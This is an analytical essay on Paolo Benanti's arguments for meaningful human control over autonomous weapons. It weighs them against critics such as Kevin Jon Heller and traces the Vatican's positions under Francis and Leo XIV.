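# Paolo Benanti on autonomous weapons and AI in war

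## Who Benanti is and what the debate on autonomous weapons is about

Paolo Benanti (Rome, 1973) is a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who has advised two popes, Francis and Leo XIV, on artificial intelligence. He has taken a position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. In *I droni possono decidere da soli se e quando uccidere* ("Drones can decide by themselves if and when to kill"), a 2021 article for the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, Benanti and the political philosopher Sebastiano Maffettone argued that every weapon system needs meaningful human control. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is among those who want a ban.

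### Career and offices

Benanti studied engineering at Rome's Sapienza University but left a year short of his degree to become a friar, according to VOA's *Vatican Expert on AI Raises Concerns -- And Hope -- For New Technology* (2024). He entered the Third Order Regular, a branch of the Franciscans, in 1999. His superior asked him to study ethics, and he chose the ethics of technology "to merge the two aspects of my life", he told Tews (2025) in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He received his doctorate in moral theology from the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome in 2012, with a dissertation on the cyborg. He taught at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at LUISS, another university in Rome, according to the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, a speaker's page at the University of Notre Dame. Many profiles still list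 him at the Gregorian.

Benanti served on the AI task force that assisted the Italian government's Agency for Digital Italy, and in late 2018 the Ministry of Economic Development chose him as one of thirty experts to draft a national AI strategy. In 2020 he helped start the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a nonbinding set of principles whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres named him to an advisory body on AI, which had 38 members according to the Lucy Institute and 39 according to Vatican Media's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023). According to IHU (2024), a Brazilian Catholic news site, he became president in January 2024 of the Italian government's commission on AI and information, which advises on protecting journalism from disinformation. He also belongs to the Pontifical Academy for Life, with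 a mandate for AI.

None of these posts is in arms control. When Benanti described the UN body's tasks to Vatican Media, he talked about medicine, new wealth, inequality and machines that can sway public opinion by telling stories, but did not mention weapons.

Benanti's role at the Vatican is smaller than the headlines suggest. VOA reported that he "has the ear of Pope Francis". But in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, Benanti told Heuer (2025) that the media had misunderstood and that he did not advise the pope or whisper in anyone's ear. He said he was "only a consultant", one of the professors whom a pope appoints to help on particular topics. Consultants get a specific question, write documents and have "some kind of dialogue". Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes*, from September 2026, still introduces him as Leo XIV's AI adviser. His own description is a reason for caution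 about assuming that everything a pope says on AI reflects Benanti's views, or that Benanti always speaks for the pope.

### Algor-ethics and algocracy

Benanti is best known for the term *algoretica*, in English "algor-ethics", which means making ethical limits part of how people design, examine and govern algorithms. In an interview with Santolini (2024) for *La Stampa*, he explained it by describing an algorithm as a kind of recipe that produces a result. A lender can use one to decide who gets a loan, so the algorithm allocates resources, and allocating resources is a way of organising power. Power has often been organised unjustly, and the unjust form that worries Benanti here is what he calls algocracy, in which power works through technocratic instruments such as algorithms and citizens cannot question it. Algor-ethics is the opposite, because citizens would be able to open the black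 box, see which kinds of power they are about to entrust to algorithms, and debate this democratically.

This rests on a view of technology that he set out for Tews a year later. In his account, ethicists of technology ask how a device, once it enters society, works as "a form of order and displacement of power", rather than whether it is good or bad. The location of a metro station, for example, determines who can reach the metro. The technology that spots mouldy beans in a coffee roastery can also choose which patients an emergency room treats. Software that selects which people to attack belongs with these examples, although Benanti did not mention the battlefield.

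It is also the extreme case, because nobody can appeal against a strike that has killed him, whereas an applicant rejected by a bank's software can complain and a regulator can make the bank look again. Benanti's definition does not address a second difficulty. His remedy for algocracy is a debate among citizens about what to delegate, but the people targeted by a weapon are mostly citizens of other countries and have no say in that debate. A parliament could examine every black-box system in its arsenal, honestly discuss what it found and still vote to delegate killing. So algor-ethics, as he explained it to Santolini, gives a procedure for deciding about autonomous weapons but does not by itself rule them out. He needs a further premise to do that, about what people owe to those they may kill.

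Benanti has also used the word "algor-ethics" in a more technical sense. In remarks that Heuer prints beside the interview, he says that algor-ethics comes into being if people can turn moral value into something calculable, because only humans can perceive value, while machines are good at working with numbers. Taken alone, this idea might seem to favour autonomous weapons, provided that programmers could write the morality of killing into code.

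Some of his other remarks count against that reading. In a January interview with IHU (2024), he said that nobody can educate an AI morally, because it is not a subject, and that he would most like to give such systems the capacity to doubt their own answers. He told Vatican Media that a machine able to work out the best means to a goal needs very wide "ethical guardrails", since the end does not justify the means, and that only humans must choose the ends. He gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The owner tells it to clean the house, and it works out the rest, bumping into things and turning back.

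That division of labour looks much less safe when the machine is a weapon instead of a vacuum cleaner. A commander sets the end, such as stopping an armoured column, and the machine chooses the means, including which people die. Benanti did not say in that interview whether picking a target counts as choosing an end or a means. If it is only a means, having humans choose the ends offers rather little protection.

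### What makes a weapon autonomous

Lawyers and philosophers usually define an autonomous weapon by what it does, however simple or sophisticated its software. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) calls a weapon autonomous if it performs two critical functions, selecting a target and engaging (that is, attacking) it, without intervention by a human operator. Daniele Amoroso is a jurist and Guglielmo Tamburrini a philosopher, and Benanti and Maffettone draw on their work. Another of their papers, *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, adds the words "after its activation" to the definition. These words matter because a person always switches the weapon on, and the dispute is about how much that person knows and decides at that moment and how much is left for the machine to decide afterwards. The Vatican's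 document on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, uses nearly the same definition, describing these weapons as capable of "identifying and striking targets without direct human intervention" (quoted in Aleteia, 2026).

One example of an autonomous weapon is a munition that circles over an area, searching for a target. A soldier launches it, and its software compares the camera's images with stored images of a tank. If they match, the munition dives and explodes. The soldier may never learn which vehicle it struck.

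A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because human beings perform both critical functions, although newspapers use "drone" for both. Its crew sits in a ground station, perhaps on another continent, watches the video, picks out the tank and fires the missile. Distance still raises moral questions. Francis thought that remote control had led to an "even more cold and detached approach" to war, and *Antiqua et nova* repeats his words. If the crew lets software choose the target and release the missile, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio link, the same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon.

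The debate also covers decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves a human to approve the attack. For example, a program might analyze a night's intercepted calls and aerial footage and list forty buildings in order of priority. An officer approves the list, and pilots bomb the buildings. Like most writers, the Italian newsletter Legge Zero, in *Guerra e prompt*, distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons because the AI supports human analysis and does not take the lethal decision directly, though it can still influence what people do. Under the definition above, the program is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each building. Tamburrini (2024), in *L'IA nell'azione bellica*, accordingly treats the two separately. He traces the conflict with just war theory and the law to the technology itself in the case of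 autonomous weapons, and to the circumstances in which soldiers use it in the case of decision-support systems.

Armies already use AI in much of this chain. Pace (2026), in *Onu, l'intelligenza artificiale avanza negli arsenali*, lists intelligence analysis, target identification, cyberattacks and drone piloting among the military uses of AI. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warns in the same article that faster decisions could leave less and less room for human judgement.

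Sources disagree on whether an autonomous weapon has already killed anyone. In 2021, Benanti and Maffettone treated the first victims as an established fact, based on a UN panel's report about Libya. *Il capitalismo ha armato le macchine contro di noi* (Bassani, 2026) cites a June 2026 *New Scientist* article with a headline about fully autonomous drones killing soldiers for the first time. Two months later, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, still put the event in the future. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes their joint statement that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans by machines.

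Part of this disagreement is probably about evidence, since a wrecked drone may not show whether a person or a program chose its target. It may also be partly about words, since one can argue either way about whether a munition that searches for tanks and kills the crew inside "targeted humans".

### The rules of war and human control

Just war theory separates the question of whether a war is permissible at all (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how soldiers may wage it (*jus in bello*). The debate on autonomous weapons falls mostly under *jus in bello*, whose rules apply even to the side with a just cause, so an army repelling an invasion still may not shell a market. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, turns these ideas into binding duties, and two of them recur in discussions of autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians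 and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

These duties are hard for a machine in different ways. Software is good at recognition tasks, but distinction can also require judgment, as when a farmer is carrying a rifle or a soldier is trying to surrender. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh likely civilian deaths against, for example, the value of a bridge. The two have no common unit, and the bridge's value may change with the day's plan. Proportionality would be the hardest test of Benanti's hope of making moral value calculable.

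Many critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for meaningful human control, which means that a human must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British group Article 36 put the idea at the centre of the debate with a series of papers arguing that international law should require such control "over individual attacks". The word "individual" makes this requirement demanding, because a minister who approves a weapon for service, or a general who approves a campaign, has not yet controlled any single attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini also observe that people across the range of opinion now agree that weapons should remain under human control. Such agreement is easier while nobody has settled what "meaningful" requires.

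States have not yet turned the principle into law. Guterres and Spoljaric first called for specific prohibitions and restrictions in 2023. In August 2026 they urged states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument at that November's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place.

### What Benanti has published on weapons

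Benanti has made few known statements on weapons for someone who writes and speaks so much, though his columns and lectures may well contain others. Only one of the known statements, the *Corriere* article of 17 June 2021, is entirely about autonomous weapons, and he wrote it with Maffettone.

Three years later, the day after Francis addressed the G7 summit, Benanti (2024) published a commentary on the speech in *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper. Near the end, he calls for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, with greater and meaningful human control as the first step, and adds that no machine should ever have the power to decide to take a human life. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Francis as saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Benanti follows the pope so closely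 that the passage is good evidence that he agrees but adds little argument of his own.

Benanti says less about weapons in his interviews, so his reasons for wanting human control over them have to come almost entirely from the 2021 article. In December 2023 he told Vatican Media that the pistol, the machine gun, the bomb and the atomic bomb are steps in military innovation, but that nobody thinks the atomic bomb is better or kinder than the pistol. He was explaining that innovation is not the same as development, which has to serve the common good. When he told Heuer that AI "can easily be weaponized", he went straight on to language and culture, and the tool that "could become a weapon" in his talk with Tews was software that nudges people's choices. He came closest to discussing arms control when Heuer asked whether AI needs something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear arms.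 Benanti replied that it was debatable whether that treaty worked, "but something is better than nothing", and that the real problem was enforcement, because there is no global police.

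## Benanti's argument for human control over lethal force

Benanti and Maffettone opened their article of 17 June 2021 with recent news reports that killer robots might have hunted people by themselves for the first time. The news came from a UN panel of experts on Libya. Benanti and Maffettone wrote that it obliges everyone to ask whether people can let such a system kill a human being.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

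The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In March 2020 the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, went on the offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reprints the panel's account of the offensive. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

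Benanti and Maffettone wrote that the Kargu-2 had killed soldiers in Libya, and later in the article they called attacks by drones that choose their own targets *fatti accertati*, established facts. But the panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and the word "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft struck which convoy. Even a weapon that can attack without a data link may have had one that day. The panel mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, which the technology site The Verge took to mean Haftar's troops, but in context the phrase refers to the troops' Pantsir anti-aircraft missile systems.

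The Verge published specialists' doubts on 3 June, two weeks before the *Corriere* article. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, said that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first to write about the incident, thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" targeting by AI. But bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* reported that he too left open whether anyone had died, beginning a key sentence with "If anyone was killed".

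STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and stressed that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. He had an obvious interest in saying so. His company had advertised the Kargu-2's machine learning as effective against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", and it now markets swarms in which each drone "is capable of making its own decisions". What happened may never be known because, as Kallenborn noted, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program flies it.

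Benanti and Maffettone presented a possibility as a fact, but this only slightly weakens their argument. They used the incident to show that autonomous weapons are not just hypothetical, and they could have shown this without Libya. Amoroso and Tamburrini had already listed several existing weapons that meet the usual definition in 2017. One is the Super aEgis II, a fixed gun for the border between the two Koreas, which in its unsupervised mode tracks intruders and determines whether to fire at them. Whether it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill also doesn't depend on whether a machine has already done so. A well-documented case would have helped answer other questions, such as how often the weapon hit the wrong people and whether anyone was held responsible, but the panel's paragraphs on the Kargu-2 cover neither.

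### The argument in five steps

The article is short and moves quickly. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Killing is wrong in general, and ethics, religion and law all discourage it. But most people accept some killing, in self-defence and in war.
2. A just cause does not license every means. Some people hold that with Hitler on the other side nobody should fuss over details, but how an army fights is a separate moral question from why it fights.
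3. Killing from a distance already raises problems, even if a human pilots the drone. One side runs no risk and has no occasion for courage. War becomes easier to start. Drones may bypass the distinction between combatants and civilians, and they may tempt their users into disproportionate force, because destruction is easy and costs the attacker nothing.
4. Drones that choose their own targets take away the human too. This raises four concerns: compliance with humanitarian law, the attribution of responsibility, violations of human dignity, and a greater risk to peace and international stability.
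5. Therefore weapon systems must always have meaningful human control, above all over the selection and attack of targets.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, since the first three apply equally to a drone with a pilot. Yet Benanti and Maffettone cover the four concerns in a single sentence. They credit the list to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had drawn it from a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The end of the article also follows a passage in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* almost word for word. Benanti and Maffettone add an argument from just war theory that leads to this conclusion. They also add the claim that algor-ethics and "roboethics" require and justify human control, but do not explain how. Algor-ethics needs a further premise to rule anything out,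 and the concern about dignity is the most likely candidate.

While discussing remote killing, they raise one objection themselves, asking why an army shouldn't use it if it can get the same results and spare lives. They reply that fewer deaths and risks could make it easier to decide to go to war.

The objection is stronger against autonomous weapons than against piloted ones. The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2014) argued that increasingly autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths and war crimes. Heyns himself granted that if machines could obey the law better than people, "there could in fact be an obligation to use them". Benanti and Maffettone's reply concerns the decision to start a war, so it doesn't help a commander already fighting one. If that commander can send either a gun crew that will probably kill twelve bystanders or a machine that will probably kill two, Benanti and Maffettone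 need one of the other concerns to argue against sending the machine.

### Humanitarian law

Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that obeying humanitarian law requires situational awareness and judgement that only humans now have and robots are unlikely to have soon. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, attacks this way of thinking at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He accuses critics of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps anger and fear in check.

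He argues in part that the law requires less insight than critics suppose. Soldiers may lawfully attack a uniformed enemy who has not surrendered and can still fight, whatever that enemy is thinking. Recognising a uniform is object classification, which software does well.

The larger part is about human failings. Heller cites a study in which 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. In another study, anxious police officers shot almost one in five of the suspects who were surrendering. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew ignored the ship's combat system, which had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. In Kabul in 2021, American drone operators expected a suicide attack from a car of a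 particular make, discounted signs that the car they were watching was a civilian's, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Training seems to help little, since experienced officers in a simulated air-defence exercise showed the same biases as novices.

This evidence is hard to dismiss, and it refutes any argument that assumes human judgement is reliable. But it does not show that a machine would have done better in the same places, and Heller admits that there is no guarantee of this. In 2021 the Red Cross observed that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods and where there were no civilians, so a good record there would be little evidence of how the weapons would perform in a crowded city. A fault in a targeting program is also present in every copy of the weapon, whereas one soldier's panic usually does not spread to others.

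Heller would replace human control with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". In the calm before the fighting, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and check that the weapon can handle the mission. They would not supervise it afterwards, because Heller thinks operators under pressure trust the machine too much or too little and cannot keep up with its speed. However, certification does not cover changes after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, a munition that can patrol an area for several hours in search of targets. If civilians enter the area during that time, somebody needs to be able to call off the attack.

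Even so, this dispute is empirical. A machine that recognised civilians and surrendering soldiers more reliably than people do, and reacted when civilians arrived, would remove most of the concern. Heyns's pessimistic assessment is a poor basis for a permanent rule, because he made it in 2013 and AI has improved enormously since.

### Responsibility

If a machine kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Nobody can punish the weapon, and the programmer, manufacturer, commander and operator can each blame the others.

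Heller answers that this counts against autonomous weapons only if they leave more killings unpunished than human soldiers do. Anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to massacre civilians already commits a war crime under existing law, and will probably leave traces in its software. Having many people involved can even help the prosecutor. If a weapon mistakes policemen for soldiers, the programmer who tested it may have known about the flaw even if the officer who launched it did not. The remaining cases are genuine accidents, which the law already excuses. A soldier who destroys an ambulance honestly believing it is a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent.

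Heller is mostly right about criminal liability. But people also answer for killing outside the courts, and human control is valuable there because it makes the blame fair. Investigators can ask the soldier who hit the ambulance what he saw, and his superiors can retrain him or take him off duty. If a weapon picked out the ambulance, engineers can read its log, but there may be nobody who looked at that vehicle and misjudged it. A state could close this gap by decreeing that whoever launches the weapon must answer for everything it hits, but that would be unfair to an officer who could neither foresee the attack nor stop it.

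A more accurate machine would kill fewer people by mistake, but the relatives of those it did kill would still want to know who was responsible.

### Human dignity

Benanti and Maffettone write that the new drones can decide for themselves which targets to choose and, if they see fit, eliminate them. Heller thinks such language causes much of the confusion. In his view, a weapon only follows a rule, such as to fire if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95% and otherwise to keep searching. He thinks the people who set the rule, not the weapon, have decided to kill.

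He also doubts that being killed by a machine is a special indignity. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people it kills either. He writes that most drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of unidentified men who fit a pattern. People under a falling shell cannot tell whether a human or a program fired it. If they could, some might prefer the machine because it feels no hatred and may kill more cleanly.

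The best reply is that a killing can violate the victim's dignity even if the victim notices nothing. Someone who poisons a sleeping man wrongs him even if he never wakes up. On this view, attackers owe it to their target that somebody considers whether they may kill this person, here and now. The planner of a bombing raid can at least consider this for a particular building at a particular hour. Where nobody does, as in some signature strikes, the older practice may also be wrong, in which case it does not justify autonomous weapons.

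In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz also draw on history but reach the opposite conclusion to Heller. They compare autonomous weapons with earlier systematic killing and argue that the weapons do dehumanise people, including those who use them. According to a summary by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, they think that users lose control and a sense of responsibility as targeting becomes a computerised routine. The dispute continued in 2025, when Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* and Heller answered with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

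This concern about dignity would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. Heller concedes that he cannot refute it and calls it "an article of faith". That is a little unfair, since no experiment could prove his own premise either, that reducing wrongful deaths matters more than how people die. But those who appeal to dignity do have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to protect it. Heller quotes three philosophers who imagine that autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000. Would it be right to refuse the weapons and let 9,000 more people die? Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2017 paper commits them to answering yes, because they put duties and rights before consequences when the two conflict. Benanti and Maffettone mention dignity once and do not discuss whether protecting it could mean more deaths.

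### Peace and stability

Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why autonomous weapons threaten peace. Wars become easier to wage if fewer soldiers take part, opposing weapons may interact in ways nobody predicted, and the fighting may become too fast for people to react.

Benanti and Maffettone made the argument about easier wars in reply to an objection they had raised themselves. Heller, their sharpest critic, finds it the most persuasive of all the objections to autonomous weapons, and thinks that critics of these weapons understate it. Voters in democracies turn against wars in which their own soldiers die. Experiments in two Western countries found that they also support military action less when more foreign civilians die. A weapon that spared both soldiers and civilians would weaken both restraints, so this concern grows as such weapons improve.

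He still has three objections to the argument. It applies equally to high-altitude bombing and even to sniper rifles. It would also restrict a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. And it would require soldiers to face avoidable danger so that their leaders hesitate to go to war. These are good reasons not to ban a weapon on this ground alone, but making war easier can still count against it. If a new weapon halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect.

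A worse difficulty for Benanti and Maffettone is that human control does not make wars harder to start. As their own third step implies, a crew that pilots a drone from another continent can have complete control over every missile and still run no risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three tasks: to stop a malfunctioning weapon, to make sure that someone is answerable, and to keep decisions about life with a moral agent. They derive these tasks from humanitarian law, responsibility and dignity, and none from the danger to peace.

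Human control does help with speed and with unpredictable interactions. Two fleets of drones that respond to each other within seconds could turn a misread radar signal into a battle before any officer understood what was happening. A person with the power to hold fire might prevent this, but better aim would not, since every weapon might hit the target it selected.

### A constraint on every weapon

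Benanti and Maffettone do not call for a ban in the article. They describe meaningful human control as a constraint on the use of any weapon system, "including autonomous ones", which implies that an autonomous weapon could satisfy it. Amoroso and Tamburrini went further in 2017, arguing for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons while allowing full autonomy for some defensive systems that only destroy objects, such as incoming rockets. Benanti called for a ban in 2024, following Pope Francis.

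How much the difference matters depends on what counts as control. If a commander only has to set the area and hours of a patrol, armies may keep munitions that search for their own targets. If a human must approve each target, the constraint amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, since no weapon may select and attack targets on its own. The article does not specify which kind of control it means.

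Benanti and Maffettone's demand for meaningful human control is broad enough to withstand one of Heller's favourite replies, that an objection to autonomous weapons also applies to weapons armies have used for decades. His examples include the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which a helicopter can drop after a sonar contact and which then seeks any submarine within range. This is a problem for someone who wants to prohibit only the newest machines, but Benanti and Maffettone can answer that the torpedo needs meaningful human control as well. They would then need to explain how much the helicopter's crew must know before releasing it, and they do not.

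## The Vatican's rule that no machine should choose to kill, and Benanti's part in it

The 2021 article left open how much a person must know and decide before a weapon strikes. Pope Francis took up the question on 14 June 2024, when he became the first pope to attend a G7 summit and asked its leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Benanti endorsed the call in print the next day, but it is unclear whether he helped write it. Leo XIV has since written an encyclical that deals with AI in war. In November 2026, diplomats in Geneva put off the binding rules that he and many governments wanted.

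### Choosing and deciding

The Vatican published the speech as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Francis begins by saying that whether a knife cuts hides or kills someone depends only on the person holding it. He thinks AI is a different kind of tool because it can adapt to its task and, if people design it that way, "make choices independent of the person".

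Francis then distinguishes choosing from deciding. A machine makes a "technical choice" when it picks one of several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings choose too, but they can also decide. He describes a decision as the more strategic part of a choice, which needs a practical evaluation, and connects it with wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy. He concludes that decisions must always stay with people, even when they are urgent, and that human dignity depends on people controlling what programs choose.

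When a munition searching for tanks dives at one, it makes a technical choice in this sense. It does not evaluate whether the crew should die that day, so if no person made that judgment beforehand, nobody made it.

The distinction between choice and decision does not by itself settle whether an army may use the munition. An officer could say that he made the decision when he judged that stopping the column justified the attack, and that he left the machine only the choice of vehicle. Heller, who wants people to certify a weapon before the fighting and then not intervene in its use, could accept most of what Francis says about decisions.

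Francis goes further in the next paragraph. He asks the leaders to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". Then he says, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." If "choose" has the meaning he has just given it, this rule forbids the machine from making even the technical choice, and the officer's earlier decision does not make that choice permissible. It also no longer matters whether picking a target counts as an end or a means, a question Benanti had left open.

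The strict reading may put too much weight on one verb. Francis was addressing politicians, and the sentence could be a forceful summary of what he had said about decisions. In the Italian text, *Papa Francesco partecipa alla sessione del G7 sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), no machine should choose *whether* to take a life, which sounds more like deciding. Still, the strict reading has some support, because Francis thinks that only people can decide, so a rule against machines deciding would forbid something they cannot do anyway.

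Immediately after the passage on weapons, Francis tells the leaders that neither users nor programmers will fully control the good use of advanced AI. He does not apply this to weapons, but it makes his first step, better control, harder to carry out. If even the designers cannot fully control a system, ordering better control may achieve little, and a ban looks more urgent.

### The G7 leaders' weaker wording

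The G7 leaders gave military AI one paragraph in their communiqué. They recognised the need for a "framework for responsible development and use" and welcomed the states that had endorsed two nonbinding texts on the subject. They encouraged more states to do the same, so that military AI would be responsible, comply with international law and enhance international security. The paragraph contains neither a ban nor a requirement that humans control weapons. PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit* put this wording next to the pope's call for a ban. The wording was probably not a response to him, because officials usually negotiate such texts in advance.

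The leaders were firmer about courts, writing two paragraphs later that AI "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges". In his speech, Francis had also described programs that help judges decide on home confinement by predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. He warned that the machine may in practice make the decision, and added that it cannot take into account people's ability to surprise us by what they do.

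The same is true of someone on a target list, who may have carried a rifle yesterday but be on his way to surrender today. The leaders protected the judge's decision but not the commander's, although it is easier to release a prisoner than to undo an air strike.

### What connects Benanti to the speech

*La Stampa* published Santolini's interview with Benanti the day after the speech. She asked how ethics could be heard at such a summit. Benanti, who did not mention weapons, replied that seven leaders of industrialised countries had listened to an "other" voice, which showed that they recognised the need for plural perspectives. He thought the pope had come to speak for a part of humanity that asks for new attention to human beings and to social justice, not to convert anyone or take the leaders' place.

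If Pope Francis had not come to convert anyone, he needed reasons that an atheist general could accept, and he seems to have seen this. He told the leaders that people who cannot agree on one set of values can still find shared principles, and he offered algor-ethics as a platform for those principles. But the reason he gave for human control was human dignity. Later in the speech he said that this concept seems to be losing its significance, so by his own account the rule rests on an idea that persuades fewer people than it used to.

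Parts of the speech sound like Benanti. Francis said technology always represents "a form of order in social relations and an arrangement of power", and Benanti told Tews almost the same thing a year later. Francis also praised the Rome Call and used the word "algor-ethics". But he presented the word as his own, citing his addresses from 2019 and 2020, and did not name Benanti.

The passage on weapons also resembles Benanti's earlier work. In 2021 Benanti and Maffettone asked for *controllo umano significativo*, meaningful human control, and in Italian Francis asked for *sempre maggiore e significativo controllo umano*. The Vatican's English version translates *significativo* as "proper", which hides the connection, while ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024) translates it as "meaningful".

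This is weak evidence that Benanti wrote the passage. Diplomats and campaigners had been using the phrase for years, and the Holy See takes part in the Geneva talks, so it could have come from many people. The remark about order and power is more distinctive, but it suggests only that the two men shared ideas, and Benanti could have taken it from the pope. Benanti has said that he was only a consultant.

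His agreement with the speech is much better documented, because his *Avvenire* commentary the day after it endorsed the ban directly.

A few weeks later, Benanti spoke in Hiroshima at "AI Ethics for Peace", a meeting where religious leaders signed the Rome Call. The Pontifical Academy for Life held it with Japanese, Emirati and Israeli partners on 9 and 10 July. Benanti's subject was generative AI, which produces text and images, rather than weapons. According to the Holy See Press Office (2024), he presented an addendum to the Rome Call on this technology. The addendum, which Religions for Peace Japan published as *Hiroshima Addendum*, applies the Rome Call's six principles to generative AI. Transparency, for example, covers what a machine generates, however lifelike it looks or sounds.

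Others at the meeting dealt with war. In his *Message of the Holy Father Francis* (2024), the pope repeated the distinction between choosing and deciding. The organisers issued a separate Hiroshima Appeal. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) says it urged states to settle every dispute peacefully so that all armed conflicts would stop at once, a far larger demand than a ban on one kind of weapon. In *Avvenire*, Benanti (2024) instead took from Hiroshima the lesson that AI needs ethical guardrails, which the religions' traditions of wisdom should help to build.

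### Leo XIV's encyclical

Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 and said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops.

Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI covers more than weapons. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he had heard troubling accounts of weapons that hardly anyone can govern effectively, and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to keep people from healthcare and jobs. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, published on a Red Cross blog, the Jesuit Owuamanam (2026) argues for taking the word literally when it comes to autonomous weapons. He fears that automated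 force will fall hardest on those least able to build such weapons or resist them.

The encyclical covers war in its paragraphs 192 to 200. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* summarises the limits in paragraph 200:

- A human person must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility.
- Nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes. It must remain under "self-aware, responsible human control".
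- The international community must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

The rule against delegation is clearer than Francis's sentence because delegating is something people do, so it no longer matters whether a machine can choose or decide. An officer who launches a munition that finds tanks on its own has delegated the use of lethal force, whatever he decided beforehand. The requirement that control be "self-aware" also means that greater accuracy alone could never qualify a machine for the task.

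Human Rights Watch quotes Leo as wanting responsibility defined at every stage, from those who design the systems to those who "rely on them for concrete decisions". The last phrase seems to include an officer who only approves a list that software has drawn up. Settling in advance who answers for what would make it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else, though it would not remove that worry.

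The shared framework addresses the danger that new weapons make wars easier to start, which human control does little to reduce. Leo also writes in paragraph 192 that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are more effective ways to resolve conflicts.

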